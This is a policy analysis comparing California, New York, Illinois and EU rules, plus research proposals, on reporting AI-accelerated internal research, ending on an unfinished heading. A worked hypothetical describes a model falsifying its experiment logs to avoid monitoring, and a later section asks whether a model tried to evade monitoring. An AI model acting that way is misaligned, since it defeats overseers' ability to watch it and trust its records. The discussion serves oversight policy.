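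The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report as it learns more.

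### What happens to the reports in California

Internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES must restrict access to internal-use material to personnel with a specific need to know and protect it from unauthorised access.

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but the statute doesn't require it to review their internal-use summaries. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES will also give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, but that report doesn't have to cover the summaries. A developer could therefore disclose a sharp acceleration in a summary, in full compliance with the law, without anyone outside Cal OES learning of it.

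Sharing with the federal government is even less certain. Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports and employee reports made under the law's whistleblower rules to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The clause does not mention internal-use summaries. It doesn't prohibit sharing them either, and an official might argue that certain people in Washington have a specific need to know. But a cautious lawyer would probably advise against it, because the clause lists the other two kinds of report and omits this one. The officials best placed to judge a shift in the balance of power might therefore never see the summaries, which are the documents most likely to mention one.

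A large frontier developer that fails to send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company that barely met the revenue threshold, $1 million would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

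SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, or where federal law preempts it. If a contract with a defence agency barred a developer from disclosing anything about a particular model, the developer might have grounds to leave that model out of its summary to California.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions of a large frontier developer, a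 catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, so developers have no more duty to report faster research in New York than in California.

New York's law differs from California's in the deadline for reports and in how they are handled. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also receives the internal-use summary every three months unless it agrees to a different schedule. Unlike Cal OES, the office has express authority to share these summaries with other government bodies, so the federal government might receive them from New York.

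The department can also make rules to implement the law, a broad power that Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts with California's approach. It might use this power to specify what an internal-use summary must contain, and perhaps to ask for data on how far AI has sped up a company's research. No one has tested whether it could demand such data from a developer that had found no listed catastrophic risk. Large developers must also file a statement naming three people whom officials can contact with questions. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

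The act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, a limit that matters particularly for internal models. If a company trained a model on servers in Texas and used it only in its San Francisco office, the act might not cover that model, even if New Yorkers used the company's other models.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also uses California's definitions. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and to its attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred. They must also send internal-use summaries to the agency every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the agency agrees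 to. As in California, the onward-sharing clause covers incident reports but not the summaries.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The subsection on internal-use summaries has no later start date, so it appears to apply from the beginning of 2027. During that year, a developer would have to summarise any assessment of internal use for Illinois, but would not yet need an Illinois framework for making such assessments.

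The audits could eventually make the summaries more reliable. Each year an independent auditor will check whether a large developer has complied with the section of the law that requires the summaries, and will have access to unredacted versions of what the developer published. The auditor could then find that the developer had made an assessment and failed to report it. But if the developer had never assessed the effect of faster research, the auditor would have no reason to object unless the developer's own framework required that assessment.

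### The European Union

The EU AI Act has the earliest trigger of the laws considered here. Under Articles 51 and 52, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, is presumed to be a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that the model will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so this notice can arrive before training ends.

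Officials learn from the notice that a very large model exists or is coming, but not whether it can do AI research. A company might train many such models at an ordinary pace, so the Commission could not infer from the notice alone that AI research was accelerating. But it might hear of an American company's next model before any US federal agency did.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to the subject. The Code is a voluntary means of showing compliance with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined. Signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability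 distribution, but the company has to justify it and state its assumptions. The estimate is part of a safety framework, which the company gives to the Commission's AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of confirming the framework.

None of the three state laws requires a forecast of this kind. Under the Code, a company that defined one of its tiers by research automation would have to tell officials when it expected to reach that tier, perhaps a year or more ahead, but the Code does not require such a tier. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a capability that may give rise to systemic risk, so a company could well use it to define a tier for loss of control, but it could also use other measures.

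Signatories must also give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the EU market, with a short extension available in some cases. The report covers the model's capabilities, the company's assessment of its risks and its reasons for considering them acceptable. It should also describe material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as new ways of improving models discovered during development. An account of AI-driven acceleration would fit there, but by the time the report is due, the company may already have been using the model for months to develop its successor.

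The European system is weakest in its coverage of models that stay inside the company. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, add that the obligations should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that does only AI research, and that the company never intends to sell, would probably be exempt. One could argue that such a model becomes essential to the company's products once it designs the models that European customers buy, but this argument appears to be untested.

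The rules are stronger for a model that the company does plan to sell. The company must submit the compute notice during development, and signatories to the Code should assess risks throughout the model's life. Providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Act defines these by harms such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, which faster research does not involve.

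### The federal duty that lapsed

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the federal government if they were developing or planning to develop powerful models with possible military uses. They had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The order used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the states later adopted, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

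This duty applied to models in development, so federal officials could have learned of a powerful model that its developer never released. It did not require companies to report how much AI was speeding up their research. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

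Congress has not replaced it. On 2 December 2026, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

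The pending FRONTIER Act could also affect existing duties. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since released an outline under which more protective state laws would remain in force. The full revised text was not public at the end of November.

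If the federal government adopts an incident-reporting standard, Cal OES may accept compliance with it in place of compliance with the state's. That option covers only the section of SB 53 on incidents. The duty to send internal-use summaries is in a different section and would continue unless Congress preempted it.

### A worked case: 1 March 2027

A hypothetical company has revenues far above $500 million, has researchers in California, New York and Illinois, sells models in the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice. On 1 March 2027 it finds that an unreleased frontier model has doubled the company's rate of research progress. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has not deceived anyone.

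The company does not have to send anything to any government on the day of the finding, or by any deadline counted from that day. In California, its next summary of internal use is due on its regular schedule. If it sent the last one on 15 February and reports every three months, the next is due on 15 May, 75 days after the finding. If it reports every six months, the next is due on 15 August. Either summary must reflect the acceleration only if the company has by then assessed a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, that involves the faster research. Similar terms would apply in New York and Illinois, except that officials in both states would have had to agree to the six-month interval.

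In Europe, if the company plans to sell the model, it should already have sent its compute notice, because it would have known long before 1 March that training would exceed 10²⁵ operations. The doubling might show that its forecasts under the Code were badly wrong. The company would then have to consider whether its framework was still adequate. If it confirmed a revised version on 1 April, the AI Office would receive it by 8 April. The company would not have to send the Model Report until it released the model.

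| Law | Recipient | Because of the doubling alone | If the company has assessed a listed catastrophic risk from internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Cal OES | Nothing | Summary by 15 May, or by the next date on the company's own reasonable schedule |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Nothing | Summary by 15 May, or by the next date on a schedule the office has agreed |
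| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management and homeland security agency | Nothing | Summary by 15 May, or by the next date on a reasonable schedule the agency has agreed |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | European Commission's AI Office | No new notice; the compute notice was due earlier if the company plans to sell the model | Revised framework within five business days of confirming it; Model Report at release |
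| US federal law | None | Nothing | Nothing |

The state dates assume the company sent its last summary to each state on 15 February. For New York, they also assume the company develops or runs the model partly in the state.

If the company also discovered, at 9 a.m. on 1 March, that the model had been falsifying the logs of its experiments to avoid monitoring, in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, this would be a critical safety incident in all three states. The company would have to report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 4 March and to California by 16 March. If the company believed that someone might be about to die or suffer serious injury, it would have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Its incident reports would have to describe the deception and explain why it qualified, but could leave out how much faster the company's research had become.

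## The case for informing governments first

No current law requires developers to report that AI has sped up their research, and many researchers think governments should require this before they try anything more ambitious. Developers already collect much of the information, so reporting it should take little extra work. Officials can ask for it without first deciding whether an intelligence explosion is coming, since the reports would be useful even if they showed that nothing unusual was happening. Whatever officials decide later, even if it is to do nothing, they will need to know what the companies' internal models are doing.

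Supporters of informing governments first disagree about what should follow. Some would limit how quickly companies can expand automated research, while others would mainly use the information to prepare defences. Someone who doubts that AI research will accelerate rapidly can support the same reporting form as someone who expects this within two years, whereas a rule that stopped research would need much wider agreement about the danger.

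### From public benchmarks to private reports

The argument predates most of the concern about research automation. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments regularly measure AI systems. They wrote that deepfakes and facial recognition had caught officials off guard despite well over a decade of development, and that governments were relying on occasional meetings with experts, which were too slow. Regular data on AI, like the data governments have on inflation and road traffic, would let them intervene earlier and with a lighter touch than regulation. Otherwise, deployments would keep surprising governments, and they would legislate in a hurry.

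Most of this data was to come from published papers, standard tests and products on the market. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should see what an ordinary customer could see and not seek privileged access to companies' intellectual property, though companies might share confidential information about emerging security threats. Such monitoring can track facial recognition, which companies sell, but it would miss much of AI research automation, because the models that do the research may not be on sale.

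By 2024, some proposals called for AI companies to report internal information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the computing power, data and training methods. Developers would share test results, incidents and near misses more widely, with independent experts and any other developer that also contributed reports. Only governments would receive details of how a company built its models, to keep trade secrets from rivals.

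Kolt and colleagues also argued that reporting should come before regulation, because officials cannot set sensible goals for regulating a technology without seeing how companies design and use it. They gave the example of the EU AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most current AI products depend.

A year later, in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to models that companies use internally but never release. Outsiders have followed AI progress by testing new products and watching companies buy chips and build data centres. Neither method works if AI systems improve software on existing chips and the company keeps the results secret. They warned that an internal intelligence explosion "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". Governments would then have little time to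 prepare once the results became public.

Stix and colleagues illustrated this with a calculation. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and an internal AI system raises this to nine times. Because the gains compound and 9 is 3 × 3, the company now makes a normal year's algorithmic progress in six months. Its pace of algorithmic progress has doubled, although Stix and colleagues call this a tripling. The company could therefore do this with no outward sign and still not meet Anthropic's acceleration test, which also counts growth in computing power.

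### What the current proposals would put in a report

Stix and colleagues propose that companies send selected government agencies a system card, a document describing a system's capabilities and safety testing, before using the system internally. Companies already publish such cards when they release products. The agencies would also receive the companies' rules on which staff may use the system and for what. The public would get only an outline, partly to avoid encouraging rivals to race. In return, governments might offer companies physical protection for their data centres or more secure energy supplies.

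*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of capabilities developed through AI-accelerated research, including in models used only internally. The paper came out of a two-day workshop, and its authors include researchers at Chinese universities and North American institutes. The concern is "adaptation lag", in which safety measures and government fall behind the technology. The longer a government knows about a dangerous capability before malicious actors obtain it, the better its society can defend itself.

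Developers should have this practice in place by the time AI agents can improve rapidly, for example within a year, to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to improve this much with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues also define a lower threshold, at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This lower threshold is closer to what most developers mean by research automation, but the paper does not apply the disclosure recommendation to it. Under the recommendation, a company whose research had doubled in pace would have nothing to disclose unless it also saw a catastrophic risk.

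The broadest proposal covers the research process itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) want policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. The paper's signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, the paper suggests reporting the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the gains in algorithmic efficiency. Officials would need both figures because AI could do most of the work while a chip shortage kept progress at its old pace, or a single human discovery could make efficiency jump.

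Other indicators would help show whether an explosion is likely. Once AI systems do all the research, better software adds to the research workforce, but improvements also become harder to find. Economists compare the two effects with a number, *r*, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use a model in which the growth rate of software quality *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), where λ measures how much extra research labour helps and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averaging existing estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If β stayed the same and *r*, the ratio of λ to β, were 0.8, each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the last. The estimates come from three fields of AI research,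 and for two of them an *r* of 0.8 lies within the 90 per cent range of uncertainty.

The data behind these estimates are poor. Researchers have had to use the number of published authors as a stand-in for research labour. Companies could report how they divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research. People who disagree about *r* have the same reason to want these figures, which supports the claim that reporting commits nobody to a forecast.

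Chan and colleagues would also ask how a company decides to widen its internal use of AI systems as researchers, where it relies on them in high-stakes decisions, how it oversees them and what incidents have occurred. They suggest that countries consider norms for reporting early-warning signs to reduce the risk of conflict. Rival states could learn of these signs under such norms, but would not learn of them from confidential notices to a company's home government.

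Some companies already publish such figures. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of research work its systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI has counted days of agent work for each day of human work. An official could not tell from these two measures which company had automated more of its research, so Chan and colleagues ask for standard measures.

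*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list of questions. The list covers any model a company uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the model too. A company would report what share of its internal inference computing these models use, whether they typically work for minutes, hours or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews.

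For companies that object to the full list, Charnock and colleagues choose four priorities:

- the worrying behaviours the company monitors, and its planned response to them;
- how far internal models differ in capability from public ones;
- the safeguards on internal models;
- the proportion of pipeline changes that an expert reviews.

None of these would show an official how fast the company's research was moving. A shift of computing power towards internal use might, but publishing data on this could reveal the company's strategy and push rivals to automate faster. This is a good reason to send the data to a government privately.

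*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would put a similar duty into federal law. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research and how people oversee it, and would report material changes within four business days. The duty would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second test uses spending rather than revenue, it would include well-funded start-ups with no sales, which California's rule on internal-use summaries misses.

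ARI would also require each developer's safety framework to cover automated AI research and to state when the developer will notify federal authorities. Companies could no longer omit the subject, as Meta and xAI did in 2025. ARI does not think reports are enough, so it also proposes binding federal safety standards and government inspections.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. But developers' support for reporting may not extend to research automation. Anthropic's draft bill leaves it off the list of risks that evaluators would have to report, although Clark, a senior figure at the company, has put his name to a paper that asks for much more.

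### What reporting would cost

Supporters say that reporting costs little, but nobody has measured this. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a procedure. Later reports could reuse tests and documents that the company produces anyway. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed the staff time or money involved.

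Developers also have reason to worry that the information they report could help a competitor, embarrass the company or support a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour to protect companies from liability arising from their reports, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

A more serious drawback is that companies may choose not to look for what they would have to report. Kolt and colleagues note that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously. SB 53 has this weakness because a developer only has to summarise the assessments it has made. Standard indicators would reduce the problem. If every company had to report its gain in algorithmic efficiency each quarter, it could not avoid the duty by not assessing whether the gain was dangerous.

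### One notice at the threshold, or regular reports

Kolt and colleagues asked whether a date or a capability threshold should trigger disclosure, and left the question open. They observed that a threshold might be harder to define. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its own threshold, which supports that observation.

Officials know a threshold notice matters because the sender has already judged the event important. But an official who had heard nothing before would have no way to judge the claim. Anthropic's acceleration test needs a baseline from before AI contributed much to research. Without records from that period, a government would have to accept the company's baseline as well as its conclusion.

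Regular reports build those records. Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that a single measurement is often less useful than a series that shows change. For example, a one-off audit called Gender Shades found in 2018 that commercial facial recognition systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. Later audits could show whether the systems had improved, but only when someone chose to run one, whereas a continuous series would reveal a change soon after it happened.

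Scheduled reports can miss rapid changes that happen between them. Anthropic's figure for work done with only high-level supervision rose 26-fold in about five months, doubling roughly once a month if growth was steady. At that rate, a company could truthfully report a share of 3 per cent in one quarter and pass 20 per cent before its next report was due.

The two newest detailed proposals therefore combine the methods. Charnock and colleagues would require a report whenever a company's use of internal models changed significantly, or every 90 days, whichever came first. They concede that such changes may be frequent, and that a company under pressure to report each one might report carelessly. ARI's proposal would combine quarterly filings with notices of material changes. The following table applies the proposals to the hypothetical company that finds, on 1 March 2027, that an unreleased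 model has doubled its rate of progress.

| Proposal | When the developer reports | What it reports | What the government would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Before internal use of a new system begins | Capabilities, tests, safeguards and rules for staff | A system card before the finding, but no new notice because of it |
| Clymer and colleagues | Rapidly, when AI-accelerated research creates or worsens a potentially catastrophic risk | The risk | Nothing, unless the company also sees such a risk |
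| Chan and colleagues | Interval left open | AI's share of research, efficiency gains, spending, oversight and incidents | The new figures in the next report |
| Charnock and colleagues | After a significant change in internal use, or every 90 days | Capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance | A report by 16 May, or sooner if the company's use of the model has changed significantly |
| ARI | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change | Measures of research automation and human oversight | A notice by 5 March, if the doubling counts as a material change |

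The date of 16 May assumes that the company last reported on 15 February. Only under ARI's proposal could the doubling itself trigger a notice within a week, and that depends on how the law defines a material change. The definition could explicitly include a doubling of the rate of progress, which would remove the doubt. It could also include smaller increases, such as 50%, so that officials would be told before the rate doubled as well as when it did.

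### What an adequate notification would contain

If the company wrote only that it had crossed its automation threshold, an official would hardly know what to ask next. A useful notice might be three or four pages long and would draw on several of these proposals.

The notification would begin with the finding and the evidence for it. If the company can measure these things, it might report that its computing power grew 1.7-fold over the past six months, as usual, while its algorithmic efficiency rose 5.2-fold instead of the usual 1.7-fold. Multiplied together, these amount to about a 9-fold gain in six months, which normally takes a full year. The company would explain how it calculated each figure, attach the figures for earlier periods, and say whether any senior researchers disagreed with the conclusion.

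The official would then need to know why progress had sped up and whether it was likely to continue. The company would report what share of research contributions came from AI systems, now and a year earlier, and how it divided its research spending between people and computing power. If the number of human researchers had also doubled, automation might explain less of the change than it first appeared to. The company would also say what now limited its research, such as a shortage of chips or the length of training runs, and when it expected that to change.

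The notification would then describe the model, including the tasks it performs, how long it works without human direction and how it differs from anything the public can use. The agency that defends government networks would probably read this part first. If the internal model could find software flaws that no public model could, the agency would need to know which kinds so that it could start looking for them in its own systems.

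The company would also state what share of the model's changes to the training pipeline a human expert had reviewed, how it had tested its monitoring, and whether the model had tried to evade that monitoring. It would list who had access to the model and describe how it protected the weights from theft. An attacker who intercepted the notice could exploit a detailed account of the safeguards, so the company might give that part in person or through a separate secure channel.

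Finally, the notice would give the planned dates of the next large training run and the next internal deployment, along with the company's estimate of how fast research would be moving by then. It would name a senior employee who could answer questions the same day, list any other governments the company had told, and commit the company to sending an update by a fixed date. If the company did not know whether its safeguards would work on the next model, it would have to say so, since that may be the fact most likely to change what officials do.

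### Whether anyone would read the reports

A report is of little use unless someone reads and understands it. Cal OES does not have to review the internal-use summaries it receives, and an emergency-management agency may have no one on staff who can tell an alarming figure from an ordinary one.

Whittlestone and Clark foresaw a version of this problem, in which a government sets up a measurement body with weak links to the people who make decisions. They recommended starting with small projects for officials who need a specific question answered. For research automation, a cybersecurity agency might ask developers each quarter how far their internal models exceed public ones at finding software flaws. The agency would have good reason to read the replies because its plans would depend on them.

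Kolt and colleagues treat the shortage of skilled readers as a reason to fund more of them. Recipients need technical expertise, secure systems, independence and the legal authority to respond. No single agency has to receive every report, since cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies could each take those in their own field, with help from outside experts. Building this capacity would take considerable time and talent, which weakens the claim that reporting takes few resources, at least for governments. It is also a reason to start early, because staff who had read a year of uneventful reports would be better able to recognise an unusual one.

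Reports can be designed to be easier to read. If companies reported the standard indicators that Chan and colleagues want, an analyst could compare results across quarters and companies, and auditors would receive the same figures. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal by Delaney and others to make a report's length depend on how much has changed. Companies could mostly confirm their previous assessment when they had little to report, but would have to give a full account after a large jump in capability.

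ARI would require the regulator to publish an aggregate report every year and would let it order an examination of a particular developer. Both tasks would depend on the filings. The regulator would still need someone on duty with the authority to raise an alarm, because an annual deadline would not make anyone read an urgent notice on the day it arrived.

Stix and colleagues propose disaster resilience plans, which governments and companies would draw up together and a government agency would hold. The plans would set out who is responsible for what and which steps could contain an incident. A plan would take effect if an incident undermined the company's safety case for a system. A doubling of the rate of progress would not obviously count as an incident, but a company could make it count by stating in the safety case the fastest rate of progress its safeguards were designed to handle.

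## The case that a notification must trigger action

Even if a developer sends a thorough notice and a capable official reads it the same day, a government that hasn't planned its response can't act right away. Lawyers must first work out which statutes apply, agencies must settle who is in charge, and Congress may have to pass a law. Some researchers and AI company employees therefore want governments to prepare their response before any notice arrives.

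Delay is a problem because the research continues while officials debate. At twice the normal rate of progress, a company makes a year's ordinary progress during a six-month debate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

Passing a law may not be enough. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). This suggests that a precise notification trigger for AI research could also take years to write, which is a reason to start early.

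### What becomes harder once AI can do the research

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later wanted to. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep that option but does not ask them to stop development now. He examines which means of restraint would weaken while they waited.

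He assumes that governments would act by controlling computing power. States would prohibit training runs above a set size, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that would undermine the size limit. Each state would check that the others complied. People could keep using existing models.

Training is the easiest stage to control because it needs so much hardware. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a handful can run it. But as algorithms improve, training needs fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training took the same length of time, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the lower rate and about 28 at the higher one.

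| Means of restraint | What weakens it | How hard that is to reverse, according to Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Locating existing chips | Smuggling, secret stockpiles and sales to many small buyers | Difficult |
| Tracking new chips | Chip production spreading to more places | Difficult |
| Limiting the size of training runs | Better algorithms | Almost impossible |
| Limiting the size of training runs | Methods for training across many small clusters | Difficult |
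| Restricting research | Researchers moving abroad, or AI systems doing the research | Difficult |
| Preventing dangerous models from existing | A developer training one | Almost impossible |
| Political support | Dependence on AI in the economy and daily life | Difficult |
| Political support | Lobbying by AI companies | Reversible |

AI research automation would weaken several of these. It would speed up the improvements in algorithms that make the size limit less effective. It would also make research restrictions much harder to enforce. Few people can advance the frontier today, so a government could track and interview them, but it could not do the same with thousands of copies of a model. If a model could automate enough research to produce a catastrophically dangerous successor, governments would have to control its use even on small clusters. Deleting the model would not reassure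 other states, because ordinary training leaves many copies and nobody knows how to prove that none survive.

By the time a developer sends notice that it has crossed the automation threshold, the model already exists and the government can no longer prevent its training, which would have been the easiest option. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to recognise the need for restraint before anyone builds a system capable of automating AI research.

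The argument is weaker for a model that only doubles the rate of progress. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, but concedes that nobody can yet measure whether a given system could set off such a process. Better algorithms also come from experiments, which need chips, so someone who stole a research model and ran it on a few chips would probably make slow progress. A government that controlled the large clusters could therefore still do a lot after being notified.

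Barnett replies that points of no return are not visible, so governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed one. He recommends measures more modest than a halt, including tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor how data centres use their chips, and starting talks between the United States and China.

### Conditional pacing

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, notes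 that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. The letter set no threshold, and The Decoder reports that its signatories disagree among themselves.

In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) published a more specific plan in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. CAISI would first draft guidelines, taking public comments from American and foreign AI companies, chipmakers and independent evaluators. The guidelines would define unacceptable risk in automated research, the human oversight such research requires and what should happen when a company passes a threshold. The threshold could be a certain amount of improvement between successive models, or a specific ability such as finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption. The institute offers these only as illustrations.

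Once a company passed a threshold, officials would consider encouraging it to move staff and computing power out of the riskiest research. Some of these resources would go to spreading existing AI, by serving more customers or building new applications. The rest would go to making further automation safer, by improving control of the models or by preparing society for them, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

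After crossing a threshold, a company running automated research on 60,000 chips might move 30,000 to serving customers and 10,000 to safety work, and continue its research on the remaining 20,000. If defences improved, officials could raise the threshold. The institute expects that, under such a system, AI might still advance much faster than it does today.

Spreading existing AI would also reduce a company's lead over its own government, since officials and the public could use models closer to the company's best. But wider access to a model that finds software flaws could help attackers too, so the company might have to give it to defenders first.

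Under the plan, crossing a threshold triggers only "consideration" of moving resources, so officials would still have to make a decision. The institute does not ask the government or companies to commit to the guidelines. It thinks the main benefit would come from planning together for the day after an explosive growth in capabilities, which would give officials a plan to start from.

The institute also hopes agreed thresholds would make compromise easier. Someone who doubts that research will accelerate sharply can accept a threshold for sharp acceleration, because they expect nobody to reach it. The institute fears that if governments prepare nothing and serious harm follows, public anger will produce cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

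### Embedded evaluators and a speed limit

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate standards and limits on the pace of AI, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei saw little sense in earlier calls for a pause because older models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now thinks another year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the danger.

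The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Without them, a company could claim to have slowed down while continuing in private. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a public regulator, while METR, his example of an evaluator, is a private nonprofit. The Institute for Progress instead proposes placing CAISI staff inside AI companies to give the government its own source of information.

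Amodei's November essay, a sequel to his first, added principles for legislation. He would allow AI to assist with research but prevent it from building its successors without human involvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors, during which the new models could still do safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

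This is the most automatic response in any of these proposals, because the wait begins without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Anthropic*, 2026). A 60-day wait before each generation could work on the next would allow at most about six generations a year. A 90-day wait would allow about four, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would allow 26. But the wait does not limit how much better each generation can be.

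A wait could also give officials time to act on a notification. Suppose a company finished training a model on 15 January 2027 and the wait ran from the end of training, as it does in Anthropic's trial. The model could not start improving its successor until 16 March, or 15 April under the longer wait. If the company notified the government in January, officials could examine the model before it sped up any research.

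Other executives have used "pacing" to mean something different. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it would also widen the gap between a company's internal models and the ones its government can see, which is the reverse of what the Institute for Progress wants.

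### Licences, pauses and bans

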